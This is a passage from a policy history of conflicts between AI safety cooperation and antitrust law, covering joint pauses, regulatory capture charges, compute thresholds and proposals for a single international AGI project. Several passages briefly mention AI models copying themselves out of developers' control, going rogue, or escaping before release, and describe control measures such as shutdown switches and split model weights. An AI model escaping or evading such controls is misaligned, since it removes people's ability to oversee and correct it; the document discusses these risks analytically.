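Suppose several developers agree not to release any model that can carry out cyberattacks unaided until it passes a certain test. That threshold would be a product standard, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court observed that such a standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell certain products. In that case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The Court nevertheless accepted that safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and if companies with something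 to gain cannot bias the process. Developers who wanted a common threshold would therefore face less legal risk if independent experts wrote it.

The content of the threshold also matters. A test that a developer can pass by doing more work resembles an ordinary quality standard, but if nobody yet knows how to pass it, the agreement is effectively a pause. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes a promise to slow development together from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would find the second promise much easier to accept, but that promise would also do much less to slow a race.

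A joint pause in training is the riskiest agreement, because it looks most like a limit on output. Felstead's analysis starts from a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on what makes them stop:

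- If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If the developers sign a contract with one another, a court may well treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, they have a better case for the rule of reason, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
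- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

O'Keefe's argument based on a professional code would probably not protect the contract under antitrust law. He could argue that his ban does not set the level of output because it rules out only defective products, but a pause in training would hold back good models as well as bad ones.

The difficulty goes back to the problem Askell and colleagues described. To trust one another, developers need ways to check that everyone has stopped and penalties for anyone who has not. Felstead points out that these would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. A loose understanding would be easier to defend in court but easier to break. Even if a developer expected to win, its lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal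 agencies decide. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Felstead thinks the company's lawyers could have good reason to advise against such an agreement.

### Official guidance and proposed changes to the law

A developer that wants reassurance can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, reply that it will, or decline to state its intentions. Even after a favourable letter, the department can change its mind, and states and private plaintiffs can still sue. When Felstead wrote in 2025, no frontier developer had requested a letter about safety cooperation. He suggested that developers might fear an unclear answer, which would add to the uncertainty and perhaps invite an investigation.

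The FTC and the Justice Department used to offer more general advice. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors explained when the agencies would treat a restriction as reasonably necessary to a joint project, and set out "safety zones" in which they would presume a collaboration lawful. One zone covered competitors with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

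Felstead doubts that either limit would help frontier developers, for a reason that complicates the case for having fewer of them. An agreement among three developers is easier to negotiate and police than one among thirty, but it is harder to justify in law because it covers more of the market and leaves fewer independent rivals.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date, and did not replace them. Ferguson, not yet the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. In early 2026 the agencies, now under new leadership, opened an inquiry into possible replacements. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University wanted the agencies to presume that joint research on AI helps competition. *The “Safety” Cartel*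 reports that another submission proposed a safe harbour for joint research by companies with up to 25 per cent of the market. Comments closed in May, and in September the Justice Department was still considering what guidance to give on AI safety.

New guidelines, like a business review letter, would not bind private plaintiffs, so Felstead also proposes changes to the law. One would extend the 1993 research act to pauses that respond to a defined danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. Developers would have to agree on the pause through a transparent process, and the pause would have a time limit and be open to review. Another would follow the cybersecurity exemption and let developers exchange information about the risks of frontier models. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill along these lines.

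The information exemption is easier to defend than a pause exemption, because telling a rival about a danger does not by itself hold back any product. A pause exemption requires somebody to decide whether the danger is real, and the developers usually know the most about that and also have the most to gain from the decision.

Felstead regards a binding law as the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, obeying would not be a conspiracy. Current antitrust law thus gives people who want a pause a reason to ask for regulation instead of a private agreement, even though critics may see the request as an attempt to keep newcomers out.

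### When cooperation itself does the harm

Antitrust law can also protect safety. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for restricting competition on cleaner diesel cars. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each carmaker that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. They had not fixed prices or divided up customers. The Commission accepted some of their cooperation, such as their work on a standard filler neck for the tanks.

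Frontier developers could do something similar with a common testing standard. Agreeing to test every new model for at least two weeks could raise safety, and a cautious company could still test for four. But if they agreed that two weeks was enough and that nobody would advertise doing more, they would have little commercial reason to do better and would stop competing on safety.

A safety arrangement may also favour its members over outsiders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) counted more than 40 partners, including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid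 to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) also named Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco. The partners were to use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a model as capable.

In *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’*, which ProMarket published the same month, Singh warned that the consortium could violate section 1. Singh argues that the partners are plainly acting together and sharing sensitive information, without any government oversight, and wants regulators to make sure the project does not become a front for an illegal cartel. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, Singh also accused AI companies of having previously exaggerated security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

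Anthropic may normally choose its own customers, and section 1 does not apply to a choice it makes alone. But if the partners jointly decided whom to keep out, an excluded company could complain of a group boycott. A small maker of network equipment, for example, might have to wait for the model while Cisco used it to repair competing products. Some exclusion was part of the safety measure, because releasing the model to everybody at once would have given it to attackers before the repairs were done. That security argument weakens the longer the partners keep their privileged access after fixing the flaws.

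Closer supervision could reduce the risk of both exclusion and collusion. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommended a supervised process for writing AI safety standards, and pointed to FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. A supervisor could reject a standard whose main effect was to shut out a rival, and could stop members from treating a minimum requirement as a maximum. But it would need enough technical expertise to recognize these problems, and much of that expertise is inside the companies it would supervise.

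## Licensing, compute thresholds and the first charges of capture, 2023 and 2024

People worried about a race could ask governments for binding rules instead of relying on agreements between developers. Between May 2023 and September 2024, they proposed licences, reporting duties and a state safety law in the United States. Critics objected almost immediately that the biggest companies were asking for rules that would keep smaller ones out.

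### From Altman's licence to California's bill

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed rules for AI to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves out of their developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman wanted licensing for systems approaching AGI and did not think the models of 2023 needed it.

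The psychologist Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, wanted a review like the one for new drugs, in which a developer would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms before releasing a product to 100 million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and resisted a new agency, so even at this first hearing the large companies did not all ask for the same thing.

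Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to build the strongest models. Altman saw "benefits and danger". He said that consumers need a choice, but that having fewer developers at the leading edge leaves fewer to watch. His argument for fewer developers is about supervision, so it would hold even if they were not racing one another.

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which developed the idea in more detail. The co-authors included O'Keefe, Brundage and Hadfield, who had earlier written about cooperation between developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement might mean penalties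 from a supervisor or, more strictly, requiring a licence to train or release frontier models. Anderljung and his co-authors thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, but that it might become justified later. An appendix suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations as one simple way to decide which models to cover.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required AI developers to report large training runs but did not require a licence to train or release a model. Companies had to tell the federal government about any training run of more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters too. Such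 a cluster would need about 12 days at its full theoretical speed to reach 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had passed that number when Biden signed the order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which left little time to find out whether the reporting duty deterred anyone.

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, went further. It would have required developers of covered models to write and follow a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. As introduced, the bill defined covered models by a threshold of 10^26 training operations or similar performance. Later amendments added the condition that the computing power for the training run cost more than $100 million. A company that altered someone else's covered model took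 on the duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the alteration. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. California returned to the subject with SB 53 a year later.

### Stigler's theory and the people who applied it to AI

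Most of the critics relied, knowingly or not, on a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have associated the two ever since. He treated regulation as a product that firms obtain from the government, much as they would in a market. They may want a subsidy, fixed prices, restrictions on substitutes for what they sell, or control over who can enter the industry.

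The theory explains why politicians might adopt such a rule even though it harms most voters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $1 a year and gives each of five firms an extra $20 million. Hardly any consumer will write a letter to save a dollar, but each firm can profitably hire lobbyists. Officials then hear much more from the five firms than from everybody else, which can sway them without any bribery.

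Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and operated mainly for its benefit. A ProMarket assessment of his article calls this an overclaim. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a more modest version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule can improve safety and still favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear the expense more easily than a small innovator. The American banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their fixed costs drove many smaller banks out of the market. Peltzman's version suits AI better than Stigler's because critics can use it without having to show that the safety argument is a pretence.

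Altman faced the accusation within days. *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, called his proposal a "regulatory moat". In a post on 29 October 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of massive lobbying and of attempting regulatory capture. His complaint about the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio was that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition.

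Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also builds and funds start-ups, called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" in an interview reported by SiliconANGLE (2023). In his December 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he told the Senate that large companies, including some that would rather not compete with open-source software, had an interest in spreading fear. He said licences or burdensome reporting would then "pull up the ladder" behind them. He added that some people who promote such fears are sincere, and that charities and individuals also gain money and attention from the fears.

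The best-known critic from the anti-monopoly movement was Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University who had worked on competition policy in Biden's White House. His New York Times article, reprinted in Minnesota's Star Tribune as *How much regulation of AI is too much?* (2023), gave two reasons against regulating speculative risks. Legislators may pick the wrong technology, as Congress did in 1992 when it wrote detailed rules for digital audio tape. Complicated rules also favour firms that can spend millions on lawyers, so the strictest regulation would leave only companies like Google, Microsoft and Apple and their closest partners. Wu thought it might be no coincidence that these companies had been the strongest advocates of regulation. He did not oppose everything in Biden's order, and he accepted standardised testing and independent oversight of catastrophic risk. He also wanted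 Congress to act quickly against impersonation and other existing harms.

Others in the movement liked the order better. The Tech Oversight Project (2023) and more than ten allied groups praised it in a letter to the head of the National Economic Council and asked for further measures to stop Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon from dominating AI. These groups supported safety duties and action against monopoly as parts of the same programme.

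The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, the open-model host Hugging Face and several other companies sent Biden a letter. According to Axios, they warned that the order's reporting duties could "undermine the next generation of AI innovation". Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) quoted Ben Horowitz, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a few months later describing parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, as "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

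Stigler's theory applies as much to firms that oppose a rule as to firms that request one, and these accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in start-ups that the rules might one day cover, and Meta was giving away models that competed with OpenAI's. Meta was also one of the few signatories with enough money to cross the order's threshold soon, so the letter combined a defence of small companies with a large company's objection to being regulated.

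The large developers did not consistently lobby for regulation either. In April 2024 executives from OpenAI and Google joined Andreessen Horowitz in asking Washington for a light touch, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech's Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024). But most of that week's discussion with industry concerned antitrust, and a firm that wanted protection from newcomers could well ask for lenient antitrust enforcement too. SB 1047 is a better test, since it would have imposed safety duties on the leaders and spared nearly everyone else. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, even though it would have protected them from competition if the capture argument is right. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes, obtained several, and then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The bill's opponents may still have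 hoped for a weaker federal law, and lobbying to make a rule harmless is also a form of capture.

### What each kind of rule does to entry

A licence requirement can keep a company out even if applying is free, because the agency may refuse or take a long time to decide. A start-up that spends $1 million a month on salaries loses $6 million during a six-month wait, and its investors may prefer not to pay for a model that the agency could forbid. An established developer can cover its costs by selling its existing models while it waits. It also has staff who know the officials and can help them write the tests, which may end up resembling the ones the company already runs. A licence that the agency must grant to anyone who passes a published test is a much smaller obstacle than one that depends on whether an official thinks society needs another frontier model.

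Requirements for reports, audits and written protocols affect competition through the cost of compliance. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar who also advises technology companies, points out that some large platforms employ thousands of lawyers and can move whole teams of engineers onto compliance. Even the voluntary standards of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology contain so many recommended practices that a small company would struggle to sort through them. In its later recommendations for a national AI plan, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) described reporting requirements as a competitive threat to small developers.

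The burden of compliance depends mostly on who has to pay for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that compliance costs $10 million a year regardless of the developer's size. That would equal 1 percent of a $1 billion annual training budget, but half of a $20 million one.

| Rule | Cost as a share of the $1 billion budget | Cost as a share of the $20 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer pays $10 million | 1% | 50% |
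| Only developers with budgets above $100 million pay $10 million | 1% | 0% |
| Only developers with budgets above $15 million pay $10 million | 1% | 50% |
| Every developer pays 1 per cent of its budget | 1% | 1% |

The large developer pays the same under all four rules, while the small one pays anywhere from nothing to half its budget, even though the duties are the same. An exemption set at $100 million even gives small developers a slight advantage over large ones. If the exemption is set at $15 million, legislators can truthfully say that they have exempted small firms, but this one still faces a heavy cost.

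An exemption also imposes a sudden cost on a company that grows past the threshold. Under the second rule, a developer that raised its budget from $90 million to $110 million would start paying for compliance, which would take half of the extra $20 million. It might choose to stay at $99 million instead. Legislators could soften this effect by phasing the duties in.

Critics and advocates often mean different companies when they argue about entry. A newcomer that needs $1 billion to reach the frontier is unlikely to give up because compliance adds 1 per cent to that cost. Compliance costs matter more to companies behind the frontier, which may never build a frontier model but compete with the leaders for customers. So a badly placed threshold could make the wider market less competitive even if the number of frontier developers stayed the same.

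A cap on training compute differs from all these costs because no developer can pay to exceed it. A law forbidding training runs above 10^26 operations applies equally to a company with $1 billion and one with $20 million. The cap stops the leaders first and lets everyone behind them continue up to the limit, so it need not favour the largest firms and could leave more developers level with one another. Incumbents gain if they may keep selling models they trained above the limit before the law took effect, or if the government lets selected developers exceed it. An exception for a single developer would create a legal monopoly over everything above the cap, which rivals could not challenge whatever their money or skill.

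Governments can also restrict development through the supply of chips. In February 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which remains the fullest account of this approach. The approach relies on chips having few suppliers and being physical goods, which governments can count and deny to particular buyers. Regulators could monitor who is training large models, decide who gets computing power, or enforce limits, for example by restricting how many chips can work together. Monitoring need not exclude anyone, but deciding who gets chips can remove a developer altogether, as export controls are meant to do to foreign developers. A government could also use that power to supply universities and start-ups that cannot afford enough chips.

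Sastry, Heim and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance would give someone a great deal of power, and warn that careless or overly broad controls could threaten privacy, damage the economy and centralise power. Their safeguards include exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls regularly and giving affected parties procedural protections. For the riskiest training runs, they discuss requiring the consent of several parties so that none could decide alone. These precautions would help against an official who abuses the system, but they would leave the supply of chips as concentrated as before.

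### Who the thresholds would catch

Advocates had an answer to the charge of capture from the start. According to Hendrix's transcript of the May 2023 hearing, Altman said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He did not want to slow down start-ups, open-source projects or independent researchers, and he said one danger of regulation was a burden that only a company like his could handle. Marcus added that a captured agency might appear to act while only keeping out "the little players". *Frontier AI Regulation*, Biden's order and SB 1047 all took the same approach, with light duties or none below a high threshold. Wu's picture of a market left to Google, Microsoft and Apple fits a strict rule for everybody, which none of these proposals was.

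The critics' best reply is that a threshold stays fixed while the cost of training changes. A rough calculation shows the effect. A leading Nvidia chip of 2024 could perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Suppose a training run achieves 40 per cent of this and a chip rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, and the hypothetical $10 million compliance bill adds 7 per cent. If the price of computing falls to a tenth, the same run costs $14 million and compliance adds 72 per cent. A rule written for the largest companies would then apply to fairly small ones, even though legislators had not voted to extend it.

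SB 1047's second condition, a training cost above $100 million, guarded against this. At half the rental price, the run would cost $69 million, so the bill would have exempted the developer, while Biden's order would still have covered it. But the model would be just as capable. Researchers also keep finding ways to match a model's capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the compute threshold too. Newsom vetoed the bill over the opposite worry, that it would miss dangerous small models. Once dangerous models become cheap to train, a legislature can exempt cheap models to protect small companies, or keep covering dangerous models and regulate more small companies, but it cannot do both.

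Altman told the senators that he would prefer to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, though he admitted that this was harder. A threshold based on capabilities would cover a dangerous model of any size. But while a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, it can find out what the model can do only during or after training, so a start-up could spend its whole budget before discovering that it needs a licence.

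A rule can also let officials change its threshold over time. Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute figure from 2027, while the $100 million figure would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation. Such updates answer the complaint about fixed numbers, but they also give companies a reason to lobby the agency. An incumbent could press for a low threshold to burden its rivals, or for a high one to escape the rule itself.

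Ng rejected compute as a measure altogether. He compared it to the horsepower of an electric motor, since a regulator can't infer much from horsepower about whether someone will put the motor in a blender or a weapon. He still accepted that larger firms should have heavier duties, but proposed measuring size by the number of users, because a service with 100 million users can spread more disinformation than one with 100. Counting users works well for harms that grow with the audience, but badly for a model that helps one person make a biological weapon, or that escapes its developer's control before it has any customers.

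A disagreement about the size of the danger underlies the dispute over measurement. In what he called a hypothetical calculation, Ng put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue with an aim that would wipe out humanity at under 0.1 per cent, the chance that other systems fail to stop it at under 1 per cent, and the chance that it gains the means at under 1 per cent. Multiplying these gives a risk of under one in ten million over a century. The second figure could be much too low if several leading systems had the same flaw, because the systems meant to stop the rogue one might fail in the same way. Anyone who accepts Ng's result will think almost no barrier to entry is justified as protection against extinction, while someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could accept the loss of several competitors to halve it.

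Perault concedes that safety gains might justify a more concentrated market, but says legislators know very little about the tradeoff. Congress has no equivalent of the White House office that weighs the costs and benefits of agencies' rules. He reports that some leaders of the anti-monopoly movement therefore prefer to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. One of them, the journalist David Dayen, argued in 2024 that consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust law already cover AI. Those laws can punish a company that defrauds its customers or discriminates against job applicants. But they mostly apply after the harm, which is too late for the catastrophes the licensing proposals were meant to prevent.

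## Proposals for a single joint frontier project, 2018 to 2026

Licences and compute thresholds would leave several developers at the frontier. Some safety advocates would prefer a single joint project, run by governments or by companies that used to compete. These proposals conflict most sharply with anti-monopoly aims because the monopoly is often deliberate. They differ considerably in who would control the project and whether anyone else could keep working at the frontier.

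### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

One of the earliest proposals is the Assist Clause in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, which Hua and Belfield examined under EU law. OpenAI worried that late AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

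The promise in OpenAI's Charter binds only OpenAI and bans nothing. If there were five frontier developers and OpenAI joined one of the others, four would remain and could keep racing. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI. The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", so the company has professed both of the aims in this dispute since 2018.

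The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object on condition that the new company used the Charter's principles, according to Delaware News (2025). In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a group of critics welcomed this condition but pointed out that the clause did not legally bind the company because it was not in the certificate of incorporation.

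OpenAI's recent statements give little sign that it expects to use the clause. Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*. He expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further, a much weaker commitment than a promise to stop. He also wrote that it would be much better for people to hold power in a decentralised way than for a handful of companies to control superintelligence.

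The wording of the trigger causes a further problem because the clause applies only if somebody else gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" in September 2026 and said he thought AGI had arrived. A company that believes it has already built AGI can argue that the clause no longer matters. Someone who thinks AGI is still a year or two away could reply that a rival may well now have a better-than-even chance of building it, and that OpenAI should be deciding whom to help.

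Altman may have returned to the idea of a merger in October 2026. *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that he described two ways the race might end. In one, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merge. In the other, the first company to build self-improving AI uses the profits to melt everyone else's chips. The report is second-hand, and it presents the merger as a possible outcome, not as his proposal.

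### One laboratory for the world

In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth proposed in the Financial Times what he called the Island. Researchers could work on the most powerful systems only inside a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, and governments would outlaw all other attempts to build them. Companies could sell such a system only after it had been shown to be safe to release. Hogarth only sketched the idea and did not specify which countries would run the facility. He became chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce a couple of months later.

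That October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international organisation based on a similar idea. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs, and would withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis thought that checks on finished models come too late, because a system may acquire dangerous abilities during training, when someone needs to be able to stop it.

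Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in California's SB 53. A run of that size costs about $1.4 million at $2 an hour for a leading 2024 chip, so the ban would have covered companies far smaller than OpenAI. They wanted the limit to fall as training methods improved. The ban would have exempted narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud.

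MAGIC would begin at about the level of GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model, and look for designs that were provably safe at that level. It would move on to more capable models only if it succeeded. Its scientists would work in separate groups on computers isolated from the internet, risk prison for leaking secrets, and sign non-compete clauses that barred them from similar work after they left. Anti-monopoly campaigners have fought such clauses for years, and the FTC tried to ban most of them in 2024.

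Any state could join MAGIC, and members would share the scientific results and eventually the profits, though only selected researchers would see the most advanced work. Hausenloy and colleagues presented membership as a way for poorer countries to gain some influence over a technology that a few American companies now control. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposed MAGIC, promised democratic oversight of the most dangerous systems. But the MAGIC paper sets no voting rules, so a small state can't know whether it would have any influence. Hausenloy and colleagues also do not address whether governments would agree to the ban, and they concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one.

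CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has inspired a less restrictive version of the joint project. Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017, and European researchers and politicians have since taken up the phrase. In the usual version, member states pay for computing power and a shared research staff. Each member of CERN has one vote on its council, and nobody needs CERN's permission to build a particle collider elsewhere. A CERN for AI on those terms would add a public developer and leave the private ones alone. Adding a developer could still make a race safer if the newcomer were cautious, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in their model. But some people use the same phrase for a project with a monopoly.

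In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development through a national project by 2027 or 2028, because superintelligence would decide military power and start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He imagined the leading companies joining more or less voluntarily, perhaps as contractors, while the core researchers moved to a secure site. Close allies would take part, but the US government would keep command. Aschenbrenner wanted the project to beat China, so his plan keeps the race between states that MAGIC was supposed to end. A company would struggle to continue at the frontier after the government had gathered the best researchers and most of the chips, even without a law against rivals.

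### A satellite network as the model

The most detailed and most recent design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The design is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Intelsat is a useful precedent because people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce, whereas the Manhattan Project built a weapon and CERN does science.

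The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to take part. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be shared among all countries that followed the rules. Companies and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but the companies would have no vote.

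Votes are proportional to ownership, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including the AI's goals, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The second condition may matter more. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only the other shares counted in a vote, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two thirds, and would need only the consent of five other founders.

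Voting rules would not stop an American government that seized the data centres once the project had built AGI, so Forethought proposes putting half the computing power outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country a switch that can shut the data centres down. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that nobody could use the weights without the consent of six of them.

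The ban on outside work is narrower than MAGIC's. It starts at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold, and a company could exceed that limit with the project's approval if inspectors could verify that the new model would not learn to automate much of AI research. Forethought is most worried about that ability, because AI that does AI research could improve faster than governments could react. Countries that stayed outside but respected the limit would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that ignored it would lose all trade related to AI.

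| Proposal | Members | Control | Rival frontier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | OpenAI and a safer project | Agreed case by case | Legal |
| The Island (2023) | Left open | Governments | Banned |
| MAGIC (2023) | Any state that signs | Member states, with no voting rules yet | Banned above 10^24 operations |
| CERN for AI, usual version | States that pay | Member states | Legal |
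| Aschenbrenner's project (2024) | US government, leading companies, close allies | US government | No formal ban, but little room |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Nine founding states, others by investment | United States, with six of nine founders for major decisions | Banned above 10^27 operations without approval |

### One Western project or several

A year before it published the Intelsat design, Forethought came out tentatively against centralisation. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single Western project with several. They called their note rough, and their most confident conclusion was that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

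A single project would have no Western rivals to race, which the 2013 race model suggests is an advantage. Hadshar and Davidson expected the gain to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might race one another and a government could regulate a race between several projects. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and they may build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

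A joint project's effect on a race with China is harder to predict, because it depends on the size of the American lead. Combining the computing power of several companies could speed the United States up, which might give it enough of a lead to pause at the most dangerous moment. A six-month pause would use up a three-month lead but only a quarter of a two-year lead. But China might respond by combining its own projects, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large government project might also be slow and less inventive, and politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to justify stopping while it was winning.

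A single project could also make models either easier or harder to steal. It would have fewer separate systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, so spies would probably attack it earlier and harder. If it employed more people in more buildings than the separate projects combined, it might offer more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson thought centralising was more likely to keep models away from weaker thieves, such as criminals, than from China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying. They also saw no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies.

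They expected a joint project to make things clearly worse on only one subject, power. The project would have more resources than any single competitor, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Without rivals, it would have less reason to sell its best systems widely or cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also grow closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project much more closely than five.

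A careful design could limit some of this. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbid the project from funding lobbyists or buying media companies. But a monopoly would sell good products only as long as the policy lasted, whereas a company with competitors has to sell them to survive. Hadshar and Davidson asked what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring the restrictions, and had not seen a convincing answer.

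They guessed that centralisation is "probably net bad" because they expected a large loss from concentrated power and only modest gains elsewhere. They expected the gains to be modest because regulation could handle much of the race within the West and China would probably speed up. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, at under 10 per cent. A reader who puts that chance at 50 per cent, and thinks Congress will never regulate the race, could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project.

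Some people support a single project because they think one is coming anyway and want to shape it. They argue that training runs are becoming so expensive that only one developer will be able to pay for them. High costs do limit the number of developers, but Hadshar and Davidson replied that two can survive if revenue is more than double the cost of training. For example, if a training run costs $100 billion and the market is worth $300 billion, two developers that split the market evenly earn $150 billion each, enough to pay for their own runs.

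### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

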